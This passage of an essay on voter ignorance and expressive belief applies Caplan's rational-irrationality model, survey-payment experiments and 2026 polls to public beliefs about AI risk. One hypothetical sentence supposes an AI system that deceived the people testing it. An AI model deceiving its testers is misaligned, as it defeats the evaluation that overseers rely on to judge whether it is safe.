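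The selfish citizen will still pick up some of Downs's free information. If it gives her a precision of 0.1, her belief tracks the truth weakly, with a correlation of 0.30.

### Adding an expressive pull

Now suppose that she also finds one position on AI attractive, because her friends hold it or because it suits her picture of herself. Call this position *e*. It varies from person to person with a variance of 1, and it has nothing to do with the truth. Being away from it costs her *k* times the square of the distance. If *m* is her best estimate from the evidence, the belief that costs her least overall is a weighted average,

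*b* = (*sm* + *ke*)/(*s* + *k*).

When *k* = *s*, she settles halfway between the evidence and the attractive position.

The pull also makes information less valuable to her, because she will act on only part of what she learns. The part of her expected cost that information can reduce shrinks from *s*/(1 + *t*) to *s*²/((*s* + *k*)(1 + *t*)). Her best choice of precision becomes

1 + *t* = √(*s*²/(*c*(*s* + *k*))),

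or no information if the right-hand side is 1 or less.

Take the case where *s*/*c* is 4. Without the pull she bought one unit of precision. With *k* = *s*, 1 + *t* falls from 2 to √2, so she buys only 0.41 units. Her estimate *m* then has a variance of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Since her belief is the average of *m* and *e*, its correlation with the truth is

0.29/√(0.29 + 1) ≈ 0.26,

compared with 0.71 before. If she had gone on buying a full unit of information, the correlation would have been 0.41. Most of the drop therefore comes from giving weight to the attractive position, and the rest comes from learning less.

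The effect of the cost of error is clearest when only that cost changes and the pull stays the same. In the table, *k* is always 4*c*.

| Cost of error (*s*/*c*) | Correlation without the pull | Correlation with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In this numerical version of Caplan's surgeon example, a person's beliefs follow the truth closely when mistakes have serious consequences for that person and hardly at all when they don't, even though the person's friends and self-image stay the same.

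Two of the assumptions behind these results are especially doubtful for AI. The first is that the attractive position is unrelated to the truth. If a person's friends follow the evidence, the pull towards their view can improve her beliefs. The second is that information is right on average. Someone whose sources all exaggerate or all reassure can gather a great deal of information and remain wrong. The exact figures also depend on the squared terms and on the assumption that each unit of precision takes the same effort, so only the general pattern should be applied to real beliefs.

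### Ignorance, random error and bias

The model separates three problems that people often call being misinformed. One is ignorance, where a person has so little information that her belief stays close to where it started. She would learn more if information were easier to get or if mistakes had worse consequences for her.

Random error, by contrast, scatters beliefs in all directions. It can come from noisy information or from people being attracted to different positions. Better evidence reduces the error from noisy information. Both kinds of error tend to cancel when many people's beliefs are averaged, provided the errors are independent.

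Systematic bias pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction. Suppose that *k* = *s* and that everybody's attractive position moves one unit towards dismissing the risk. Everyone's belief, and therefore the average, then moves half a unit in that direction. This doesn't change the correlation between belief and true risk. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too low still follows the temperature perfectly, and anyone who knows about the fault can correct for it. Beliefs about AI risk could therefore track the risk well and still be too low or too high, or track it badly and be right on average.

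Making information easier to get is a poor remedy for an expressive pull. With *k* = *s*, even perfect information that took no effort to get would raise the correlation only to 0.71, because half of the weight would still go to the attractive position. Raising the correlation further would require a weaker pull or a higher cost of error.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a group of people is uninformed or irrational. Caplan follows the usual reasoning in economics, that people who merely lack information should err in both directions, so errors that lean the same way are a sign of irrationality. The political scientist Stephen Bennett and the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argue instead that people who never chose to be ignorant will not form random opinions, because the culture that shapes those opinions isn't random. In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) answers that every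 normal adult knows how culture shapes belief, for example that children tend to adopt their parents' religion. He says adults can allow for this influence by studying other views or suspending judgement.

If many people's beliefs about AI risk lean the same way, that is some evidence that they hold those beliefs because they find them satisfying. The evidence is weak until someone has ruled out shared sources. If most people in a country had never thought about AI and had learned about it from the same few films, they could share a mistaken view without getting any comfort from it.

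### What someone's opinion tells a listener

If a person's opinion tracks the risk only weakly, hearing it should not change a listener's mind much. Suppose 73% of people would worry about AI if the risk were high, and 70% would worry even if it were low. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and then learns that a randomly chosen person is worried, should raise that estimate only to about 10.4%.

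Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that fit what the listener knows. The risk is high in 100 of them, and in 73 of those the person she meets is worried. The risk is low in the other 900, and in 630 of those the person is worried too. The risk is high in 73 of the 703 worlds with a worried person, so meeting one should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to 10.4%.

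If the person is calm instead, the listener is in one of 297 worlds, 27 of which have a high risk, so her estimate should fall to 9.1%. This change is slightly larger because calm people are rarer in the example, but it is still small. Her estimate should move much more if she meets someone from a group in which 90% would worry if the risk were high and only 30% if it were low. That person's worry should raise it to 25%, and their calm should lower it to 1.6%.

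The same two percentages determine how much a listener should learn from worry and from calm. A listener who discounts worried people because worry is fashionable can't then treat calm people as reliable witnesses, or the reverse. The two discounts can differ in size when one opinion is very rare. If 99% of people would worry under a high risk and 90% under a low one, a single calm person would lower the estimate to 1.1%. But a listener would need evidence for those figures, and where nearly everyone was calm, a worried person could be the more informative one.

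If the listener learns that a calm acquaintance would have been calm regardless of the risk, her estimate should return to 10%, not rise above it. The discount applies only to the fact that someone holds a view. If the acquaintance gives a reason, such as an experimental result, the listener can judge it separately, whatever made the acquaintance like it.

### Do people know that their errors are cheap?

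So far, the person in the model has behaved as if she knew how much a mistake would harm her. Bennett and Friedman deny that real voters know this. In *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* (2008), they argue that the public does not choose most of its economic errors, and that voters are "simply mistaken" rather than rationally ignorant or rationally irrational.

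Friedman set out the evidence in *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), part of a debate with the legal scholar Ilya Somin. In one survey, 70% of American voters said that their votes "really matter", and in another, 89% said that influencing government policy was an important reason they had voted. Friedman added that no more than one or two students in any of his political science classes had ever heard that a single vote might not be decisive. A person who has never considered whether one vote is likely to be decisive can't have chosen to stay ignorant because it isn't.

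Friedman also thinks the theory of rational ignorance is inconsistent. If voters knowingly learned too little to judge the candidates, they should vote at random or stay at home. Instead, most of them think they know enough. Four months before the 2012 presidential election, the Pew Research Center found that 90% of respondents said they already knew enough about Barack Obama to decide how to vote, and 69% said the same about Mitt Romney. In Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior* (2013), Friedman calls this radical ignorance. People who don't know the value of the information they lack have no reason to look for it.

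Friedman is right that voters misjudge the odds. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) surveyed voters in 13 American states before the 2010 elections for governor. The median respondent put the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race at 10%, far above the historical rate. The researchers then showed some voters a close poll and others a lopsided one. Voters changed their estimates, but those who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. In 2014 the researchers repeated the test with postcards to about 80,000 households. They could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from showing voters a close poll rather than a lopsided one.

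But a selfish voter has little reason to study even if she overestimates her influence several hundred times over. If she spreads her 10% evenly over the roughly 200 possible leads of fewer than 100 votes in either direction, she should think her vote has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of deciding the election. With $1,000 at stake, that chance is worth 50 cents, or about a minute and a half of her time. This is far less than the $10 of comfort that Caplan's trade voter gets from her belief in tariffs.

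In *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Somin says he thinks very few voters know the odds that their vote will decide an election, but most sense that they are low. They therefore make the small effort to vote but not the much larger effort to study the issues. He also suspects that people are aware of their ignorance. Voters who considered the economy the main issue in 2010 must have realised that it mattered whether the economy was growing, yet most of the public did not know whether it was. Political knowledge has also hardly risen, even though people are better educated and information is much easier to get.

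Friedman replied that free information is of no interest to people who think they already know enough. The model can represent this as overconfidence. Suppose *s*/*c* is 100, so that a person who recognised how uncertain she was would acquire nine units of precision and reach a correlation of 0.95. If she wrongly thinks her uncertainty is only a tenth as large, she will acquire none, and her belief won't follow the truth at all. Someone who finds it obvious that people could, or couldn't, just switch off a dangerous AI may be in this position. Making information easier to get or the stake somewhat larger wouldn't make them look further, because they would first have to discover that the question is harder than they thought.

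The two explanations can therefore predict different behavior when the stakes rise. Somin pointed out that people would study much harder if they sat on a small committee that chose the president. Friedman agreed, but thought this was because committee members have to explain their views to each other. Somin answered that jurors can vote without explaining anything, and that people also take care when buying a car or a laptop. Experiments that raise the penalty for error offer a more direct test.

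### Errors that nobody corrects

Caplan replies to Bennett and Friedman that people can judge the value of information without having it. For example, almost everyone deletes junk email unread, though any message could be worth a fortune. He adds that if ignorance were purely accidental, it would be hard to explain why modern Americans know so much more about driving cars than about riding horses. People learn what is useful to them, even if they never deliberately decide what to learn.

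Caplan also thinks an error can be neither deliberate nor purely accidental. A drunk driver doesn't choose to crash, but Caplan thinks it would be just as odd to call the crash a pure accident, and harsher penalties make such crashes rarer. He sees similar negligence in people who refuse to hear criticism because it upsets them, or who jump to conclusions about complicated subjects. Negligence is a lesser charge than wilful irrationality. It fits someone who has a firm opinion about the danger of AI and has never wondered what the other side thinks, but only if that person knows that AI researchers disagree.

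The argument in *AI risk and the rational voter* assumes only that experience does not correct a careless voter, which is a weaker assumption than negligence. Law & Liberty's *Somin and Friedman on Voter Ignorance* uses the same idea to reconcile the two sides. A person who votes carelessly notices no difference afterwards and keeps the habit, even if she believes that her vote matters. On this account, the model's formulas describe the habits that people would develop through trial and error, without anyone having to work the formulas out.

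The surveys that Friedman cites don't refute this version of the argument, because it makes no claim about how much influence voters think they have. It also allows for both radical and rational ignorance. Econlib's *ReadWithMe Power Without Knowledge Critiquing the Critique*, a post on Friedman's last book, objects that he treats the two as alternatives when a voter could have both. She may think she knows enough because nothing that has happened to her has suggested otherwise.

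Missing feedback can explain why a mistaken belief lasts, but not why people adopted that particular belief, which Caplan also wanted to explain. To explain that, we must also assume either that people found the belief appealing to express or that a source misled them.

The low cost of error affects people with little influence, mainly the selfish ones, but missing feedback affects everyone judging a catastrophe that has not happened yet, including altruists and the heads of AI laboratories. A surgeon who wrongly thinks he can operate safely while drunk will learn otherwise when he harms his patients. A laboratory head who wrongly thinks a system is safe has much more at stake, but may get no warning before the mistake that causes a catastrophe. Smaller AI failures can correct some of these mistaken beliefs earlier, to the extent that they resemble the larger danger and people notice them.

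## Do people answer more accurately when their own answer decides the outcome?

If people hold pleasant but mistaken beliefs because being wrong does them little harm, they should answer more accurately when they have more to lose. Researchers can't give an ordinary citizen more influence over AI or a national election, but they can pay people for correct answers and vary how much each person's answer affects the payment. Most of these experiments compare American Democrats with Republicans, because it is usually obvious which answer each party's supporters would prefer to be true.

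### Answering alone or voting in a group

Robbett and Matthews ran the most direct test of the comparison with voters in *Partisan bias and expressive voting* (2018). In June 2016 they recruited 627 Democrats and Republicans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant answered one neutral question and six factual questions on political subjects, such as immigration, police shootings and climate change. The answers did not depend on values. For example, participants had to say how much the average global temperature had changed, not whether the change was worrying.

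Some participants answered alone and earned $1 for every correct answer. Others voted in groups of 5 or 25, where each member earned $1 if a majority got the answer right. Giving a wrong answer because it made her party look good always lost a person the dollar when she answered alone, but in a group it did so only if her vote was decisive.

Malka and Adelman (2022) summarise the results in *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of experiments like this one. Without any help, Democrats and Republicans who answered alone differed by about 5 percentage points in how often they chose answers favourable to Republicans. The gap was about 13 points among those who voted, both in groups of 5 and in groups of 25. When the correct answer was unwelcome to their own party, people answering alone got it right 32% of the time. That rate was about 10 points lower in groups of 5 and about 14 points lower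 in groups of 25.

Putting people in groups lowered *p* in the formula for the value of a vote, while *B* stayed at $1. A vote in a group of 5 is decisive only if the other four split evenly. If each of them is as likely to be right as wrong, and they answer independently, this happens 37.5% of the time, so a correct vote is worth 37.5 cents. In a group of 25 it is worth about 16 cents. Voters in national elections have far less influence than people in these groups, yet even this drop in *p* made answers noticeably more partisan. But the partisan gap was no wider in groups of 25 than in groups of 5, so there is no reason to assume that it would keep growing as *p* fell to one in a million.

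The result is some evidence against the idea that people vote with other people's interests in mind. In a group of five, a decisive correct vote earned each member a dollar. Each member had a 37.5% chance of being decisive, so for someone who cared about the others as much as herself, a correct answer was worth 37.5% of $5, or about $1.88, which is more than it would have been worth if she had answered alone. She should have taken more care in the group, but participants seem to have taken less. The sums were tiny and the other members were strangers, so the result is weak evidence about how people would treat a danger to eight billion lives. But it suggests that people don't automatically become careful because others would share the benefit.

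Robbett and Matthews also tested Downs's claim that voters have no good reason to seek out information. They gave some participants free access to helpful information and charged others 50 cents a question for it. Most voters who were charged chose to stay uninformed, and they bought less information than people answering alone did. The voters' choice makes financial sense. For a lone participant with a 32% chance of being right, information that settled the question would add 68 cents to her expected winnings. For a voter in a group of 5, it would add about 26 cents, roughly half its price.

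Access to information cut the partisan gap among voters by about half, and free information reduced it most. Access did not reduce the gap among people answering alone, which was already small. But participants were less likely to look at information about political questions than about neutral ones even when it was free, so cost can't explain the difference. They may have thought they already knew the political answers, as Friedman would expect, or preferred not to find out.

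### When people believe what they say

In spring 2020 Robbett and Matthews repeated the exercise with more than 600 Americans, using questions about Covid-19. They expected people to agree on the facts once their own answers counted, but Democrats and Republicans still disagreed (*Democrats and Republicans disagree about Covid-19 facts*, Nieman Lab, 2020).

One question asked how many tests the United States had completed per million residents, compared with about 3,000 in Italy. The true figure was lower than Italy's. Voters were in groups of nine and earned a reward if at least five members answered correctly. Among Republicans, 34.2% of voters and 33.7% of those who answered alone chose the answers most favourable to the Trump administration, which put the US figure level with Italy's or higher. Among Democrats, 14.2% of voters and 12.6% of those who answered alone chose them. A question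 about the death rate produced a similar pattern.

If the Republican voters had answered only to show loyalty to their party, many of them should have stopped doing so once their own answer decided the payment. Robbett and Matthews conclude that voters in the two parties sincerely disagreed, but they could only guess why. The threat of the pandemic may have outweighed the usual urge to express loyalty, or conflicting early reports may have led the two parties' voters to believe different accounts of events.

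People's behavior also suggests that they were sincere. Malka and Adelman describe a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who asked 2,000 people in April 2020 to predict how many new COVID-19 cases the country would confirm that month. Democrats predicted more than Republicans, and paying people for accurate predictions did not narrow the difference. Location data from millions of phones showed that people in Republican-voting counties kept less distance from each other, even after the researchers adjusted for other likely causes.

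People who misjudge an infectious disease can harm themselves, unlike people who misjudge a tariff. If personal stakes reliably brought beliefs into line with the evidence, beliefs about Covid-19 should have converged sooner than most. The comparison is imperfect because a person's own risk depended on age, health and location, and knowing how many tests Italy had done didn't protect anyone. Still, the pandemic is a reason not to assume that people will agree about a danger once it can hurt them.

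### Paying for correct answers

Robbett and Matthews offered everyone money and varied only how likely each person's answer was to decide the outcome. Other researchers have compared people who can earn money for correct answers with people who, as in an ordinary survey, can't. They are looking for expressive responding, in which people give answers that favour their own side more than their underlying perceptions do.

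Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments. In the first, in 2008, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift card. In the second, in 2012, each correct answer earned between 10 cents and $1. The rewards cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% in the first experiment and about 60% in the second.

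Bullock and colleagues also worked out whom a payment should affect. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance that the answer flattering her party is correct and a 70% chance that the other answer is. If giving a correct answer is worth one unit of satisfaction to her, honesty favours the other answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units, and she will cheer for her party only if cheering is worth at least that much. A payment worth one more unit for a correct answer doubles the difference to 0.8, so she needs to enjoy cheering twice as much to carry on. In general, if *q* is the chance she gives to the flattering answer and *I* is the value of the payment, she cheers when the pleasure of it is at least

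(1 + *I*)(1 − 2*q*).

When *q* is one half, this is zero however large the payment is. Someone with no idea which answer is right loses nothing by choosing the one she likes, so paying her for correct answers won't change what she says.

For this reason, some participants in the second experiment could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. "Don't know" paid a fifth to a third as much as a correct answer, so someone who cared only about money would choose it only if she thought her chance of being right was below that fraction. Nearly half of this group's answers were "don't know", and the partisan gap was about 80% smaller than in the unpaid group.

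This result supports Somin's suspicion that many people are aware of their ignorance, at least when asked a specific question. Malka and Adelman are more sceptical about the size of the effect. The unpaid group had no "don't know" option, and Bullock and colleagues counted each "don't know" as a neutral answer. Some people who chose "don't know" might otherwise have made a sincere guess based on trust in their own party, so part of the effect may come from removing sincere guesses rather than insincere answers.

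Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna had begun similar experiments in 2004, with questions about the state of the economy. In their 2008 experiment, asking people to be accurate worked as well as paying them $2 for each correct answer, so what people lose by being wrong can't be the whole explanation. Neither the request nor the payment had any effect when the question mentioned that George W. Bush was president. A similar request also failed in the 2008 experiment by Bullock and colleagues.

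Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later chose more divisive subjects, such as global warming and voter fraud, and included questions about Covid-19 in 2020. The table gives results that Malka and Adelman compiled. Prior and his co-authors measured the gap as the percentage of errors that favoured a person's own party minus the percentage that favoured the other. The other studies measured how far apart the parties' answers were, as a percentage of the scale.

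| Experiment | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2004 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 37% |
| Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2008, president not named | 9.9 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Peterson and Iyengar, 2018–19 | 32 | 22 | 31% |
| Peterson and Iyengar, 2020, other subjects, $1 | 32 | 26 | 19% |
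| Peterson and Iyengar, 2020, Covid-19, $1 | 21 | 18 | 14% |

The Covid-19 reduction is small enough to be due to chance. Overall, payment removed a large share of the gap between the parties where they disagreed mildly and a much smaller share where they disagreed strongly. The early experiments that first drew attention to expressive responding therefore make it look more important than it is on the subjects people argue about most.

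In a 2026 reanalysis, Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, pooled the raw data from 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents. The studies tested payment and several other techniques for reducing expressive responding. On average, these techniques narrowed the gap from about 19% of the scale to about 14%, a reduction of a quarter. Payment alone reduced it by about a third, while requests for honesty or accuracy reduced it much less. Only two experiments varied the size of the payment, up to $1 an answer, and neither showed convincingly that larger payments had a larger effect.

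Graham notes that these techniques may be too weak to remove all expressive responding, so a quarter could be an underestimate. But payment can also narrow the gap without making answers more sincere, because some people look up the answers and others may give the one they expect the researchers to count as correct.

### Betting on the future

Graham's next experiment used economic predictions, because participants can't look up a statistic that doesn't exist yet. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, Democrats and Republicans swapped their views of the American economy within months. Many observers take such reversals as a sign that people are only expressing support for their party. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Graham tested this in April and May of that year. He asked more than 2,800 people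 to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered a randomly chosen group $2 for a correct prediction.

Without the offer of a bonus, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. With the offer, the gap was 0.38, a change small enough to be due to chance. The offer did make people try harder, as they spent longer on the questions and looked up more information. Graham had also asked people to write down their thoughts before they answered, and the reasoning of those who could earn the bonus was not noticeably more balanced.

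If Democrats and Republicans use different sources, or interpret the same figures differently, they can both work harder on their answers without the answers getting any closer together.

In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked Americans in September 2024 and again in March 2025 to forecast inflation over the coming year. Some participants were promised a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecasts were. The promise of payment for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts by about 70% and brought the forecasts closer to those of professionals.

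Neither timing nor recruitment easily explains the conflict, because Graham's study began only weeks after the second of these surveys and both teams recruited people through the same website. The larger payment may have mattered, and extreme answers certainly did. In March 2025, among people who weren't paid for accuracy, Democrats predicted inflation of 14.9% on average and Republicans predicted that prices would fall by 1.6%. Payment reduced this gap from 16.5 percentage points to 6.9, but the gap between the median forecasts was only 3.2 points without payment and 2.0 with it. In September 2024, payment almost closed a one-point gap between the medians. Many of the most extreme forecasts were evidently not serious, but even without payment, typical Democrats and Republicans were much closer together than their parties' averages.

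Forecasts are more like beliefs about AI risk than answers about past unemployment are, because the correct answer is still unknown when people give their opinion. However, a forecast of next year's inflation can be checked within a year, so a researcher can pay people for accurate forecasts.

### What the changed answers mean

Suppose a Republican tells a pollster that unemployment rose under a Democratic president when it fell, but would have answered correctly for a dollar. She may have known the truth and said otherwise to support her side, which political scientists call cheerleading. The clearest evidence that this happens is a 2017 survey in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's, labelled only A and B, and asked which crowd was larger. Although the answer was obvious, 15% of Trump voters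 picked the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted.

Or she may not have known the answer. She searched her memory and thought of a factory that had closed, but not of her sister, who had found a job easily. This is congenial inference, a biased judgement that a person makes on the spot. In that case the dollar would make her think again and give more weight to what she already knew about her sister, rather than make her more honest.

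Peterson and Iyengar's experiments offer some evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Before each question, participants could choose to read about the subject from a left-leaning, right-leaning, mainstream or expert source. Payment did not make them choose less partisan sources, as it might have if it had made them reason more fairly. This favours cheerleading, although a person can reason more fairly about what she remembers without changing what she reads. It is also evidence against the idea that people turn to better sources of information when being wrong has worse consequences for them.

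Under both explanations, payment should have a larger effect on strong partisans, who care more about their side, and on educated people, who are more likely to know which answer helps it. Schaffner and Luks found a similar pattern for education. The gap between Trump and Clinton voters in choosing the wrong photograph was 9 percentage points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one. But Graham's pooled data showed no clear sign that payment had a larger effect on either strong partisans or educated people, so these common explanations may be incomplete.

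Graham and Yair (2023) studied the claim that Trump won the 2020 election and concluded that people who say they believe it are unusually sincere, compared with those who express other false political beliefs. Their results contrast with findings about his earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Even similar claims from the same politician can therefore differ in how many of the people who endorse them are sincere, so a researcher who wants to know whether people sincerely dismiss or fear AI would have to test beliefs about AI separately.

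Malka and Adelman think the whole debate gives factual beliefs too much importance. In their view, people mostly act on stable loyalties and use facts to justify them. If the Republican had to admit that unemployment fell, she might say that the president had nothing to do with it. Martin Bisgaard found this in experiments on economic news, where people often accepted figures that were awkward for their party and then changed their minds about whether the government was responsible. Khanna and Sood asked people what a set of data showed about gun laws or the minimum wage. Some who correctly reported an unwelcome result then dismissed the study as unreliable.

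Malka and Adelman therefore think unpaid answers are the better guide to what people will do. In politics, people aren't paid for accuracy, and they can lose friends for being disloyal. Malka and Adelman point out that in the study by Bullock and colleagues, unpaid answers were more closely related to how people voted than paid answers were. They interpret the group experiment by Robbett and Matthews in the same way, because answers were most partisan in the condition that most resembled an election.

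Graham objects that a person who does not believe a claim should not count as a believer just because she acts like one. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since unpaid answers may predict votes better while paid answers may describe private beliefs better. We need to know what a person privately thinks to judge whether her beliefs track the truth, but society's response to a danger depends on what people do.

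These experiments were not designed to test Caplan's theory. In a post about the work of Bullock and colleagues, Caplan notes that they never mention irrationality and think they are testing sincerity. His theory is about sincere beliefs, so congenial inference is close to what he describes, while cheerleading fits expressive voting better.

The explanations imply different things about someone who tells a survey that AI poses no danger. If he is cheerleading, he might already be worried in private and would take precautions if the decision were his. If he is making a congenial inference, being responsible for the decision might lead him to weigh the evidence better. If Malka and Adelman are right, he might admit that a particular AI system deceived the people testing it, then say that the next version will fix the problem. Someone committed to the view that AI is dangerous could likewise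 accept that one system turned out to be harmless, then predict disaster from its successor instead.

### Why a smaller gap need not mean more accurate beliefs

Most of these studies measure the gap between two parties' answers, which can shrink without the answers becoming more accurate. Suppose the correct answer is 70 on a scale of 100, Democrats say 60, and Republicans say 40. If payment led both parties to say 45, the gap would vanish, but the average error would grow from 20 to 25.

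The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging than the evidence on gaps. According to Malka and Adelman, Bullock and colleagues found in a supplementary analysis that paying for correct answers did not make answers more accurate. In Peterson and Iyengar's 2020 experiment, people who could earn money were only 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to answer questions on Covid-19 correctly, and 4 or 5 points more likely on other subjects. The title of a study on how well people tell facts from opinions, *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, describes the same problem. Robbett and Matthews found a larger improvement among people whose answers were decisive, but they still got about two-thirds of the unwelcome questions wrong.

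Paying people for correct answers during a survey can make them report what they already know, or think about it more carefully, but it comes too late to make them follow the news, so it can do little about ignorance that built up over years. People who learned about politics when their mistakes had no consequences for them still answer from what they learned, including its gaps and biases, when a survey offers them a dollar. The partisan gap that remains after payment may partly result from those earlier conditions, so it doesn't refute the theory that beliefs become distorted when errors have little consequence for the person who makes them. It doesn't confirm the theory either, because people who had always had strong reasons to be accurate could disagree just as much if they trusted different sources.

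A dollar is also a small reward for giving up a belief that someone values. Caplan's trade voter could give the economists' answer once, collect the dollar and still believe what she did before.

Comparing parties also cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Across the questions in Graham's pooled data, the average answers of Democrats and Republicans correlated at 0.81 even without any treatment. People in both parties evidently share many beliefs, whether true or not. If both parties made the same mistake about AI, there would be no partisan gap for a payment to close.

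## What do the public's beliefs about AI risk respond to?

Paying people for correct answers narrows some political disagreements, but nobody pays the public to be right about AI. Public opinion could respond to new evidence, to what friends and politicians think, or to how pollsters word their questions. The closest precedent is climate change, another danger that one person can do almost nothing to prevent.

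### The precedent of climate change

In *Why we are poles apart on climate change* (2012), the Yale law and psychology professor Dan Kahan argued that an ordinary citizen gains nothing by being right about the climate, because no single consumer or voter noticeably changes the risk, but can suffer real harm by disagreeing with friends and neighbours. Kahan expects that a barber in a rural South Carolina town who asked customers to sign a petition for action on climate change would end up out of work, as the barber's congressman, Bob Inglis, did after proposing such action. Kahan thinks it is perfectly sensible for people in that position to reason in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's.

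The barber has more to lose than Caplan's trade voter, whose belief in tariffs brings her $10 worth of comfort. In the model of a person who weighs evidence against an attractive position, the barber has a very large *k* and an *s* close to zero, so evidence hardly affects his beliefs.

But he gets into trouble because of the petition. He could accept the science and keep quiet about it. Kahan's argument explains private beliefs only if people find it hard to say one thing and think another, or if they absorb the group's view without noticing.

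Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Risk-Perception Commons*, looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,540 American adults. They measured science literacy, skill with numbers, cultural values and concern about climate change. The people who scored highest on science literacy and skill with numbers were slightly less worried than those who scored lowest, and more divided. If poor understanding of science caused the disagreement, the highest scorers should have been the most worried and the most united. Knowing more science went with less concern among people whose values inclined them to dismiss the evidence, and with more concern among people whose values inclined them to accept it.

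Kahan's explanation is that people who reason well are better at finding reasons for what their group already thinks. He also cites research in which people were more willing to treat a member of the US National Academy of Sciences as a climate expert if the scientist agreed with their group. In another study, the two sides disagreed even about the recent weather, and their impressions had little to do with the weather records.

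The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that learning science would push anyone further from the other side. People who know more science probably also read more news. If individualists and egalitarians trust different sources, reading more could drive them further apart even if nobody was afraid of losing friends. This is close to Bennett and Friedman's view that people who share a culture can share its errors without benefiting from them.

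Experiments with messages about scientific consensus are more encouraging. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Both conservatives and liberals then raised their estimates of the scientific consensus, and the two groups' estimates moved closer together. That suggests part of the division came from not knowing what scientists thought. Kahan has replied that people's own beliefs about the climate moved much less than their estimates of the consensus, and that people can give a higher estimate just by repeating the figure they read a minute earlier. Researchers disagree widely about the risk from AI, so there is no similar figure to give the public.

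Kahan doesn't think that every danger divides people in this way. Individualists and egalitarians agree that mobile-phone radiation is harmless, for example, because people usually learn about science from others who share their values, and what they learn is usually accurate. Loyalty starts to distort beliefs when a position becomes a sign of which side someone is on. His theory therefore predicts that loyalty will distort beliefs about AI only if opinions on AI also become signs of which side someone is on.

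### How worried is the public?

Most Americans are worried about AI risk, although *AI risk and the rational voter* suggests that ordinary people would serve their own goals best by ignoring it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

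These results do not depend on one pollster's methods. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and in all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

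This is a problem for any version of the argument in which people simply believe what comforts them. The people in the post's examples dismiss the risk, which is not typical of Americans in 2026.

However, people can worry about AI without paying much attention to it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, named two other issues instead. Most of the voters who did name AI did not think extinction was likely.

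Some of the voters who expected extinction may have had a coherent reason for their ranking, such as thinking that it was a long way off or that no politician could prevent it. But Downs's free information would also produce this combination, because people hear enough about AI to have an answer ready and then get on with other things. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure".

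People can tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI as easily as they can say they aren't, and neither answer commits them to anything. The same is true of supporting a policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so.

So the polls contradict the expectation that people will ignore or dismiss the risk, but people's beliefs may still follow the true risk only weakly. The 73% figure is a useful warning only if far fewer people would be concerned when the risk was low. No pollster can measure that directly, but researchers can look at what makes people's answers change.

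### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can turn a large majority into a minority. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were at least somewhat concerned. Jain's poll asked whether extinction was likely, and 27% said it was. The samples and dates differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure of 63% from a third poll that September. Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if any chance counts as a risk, but the result doesn't show that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

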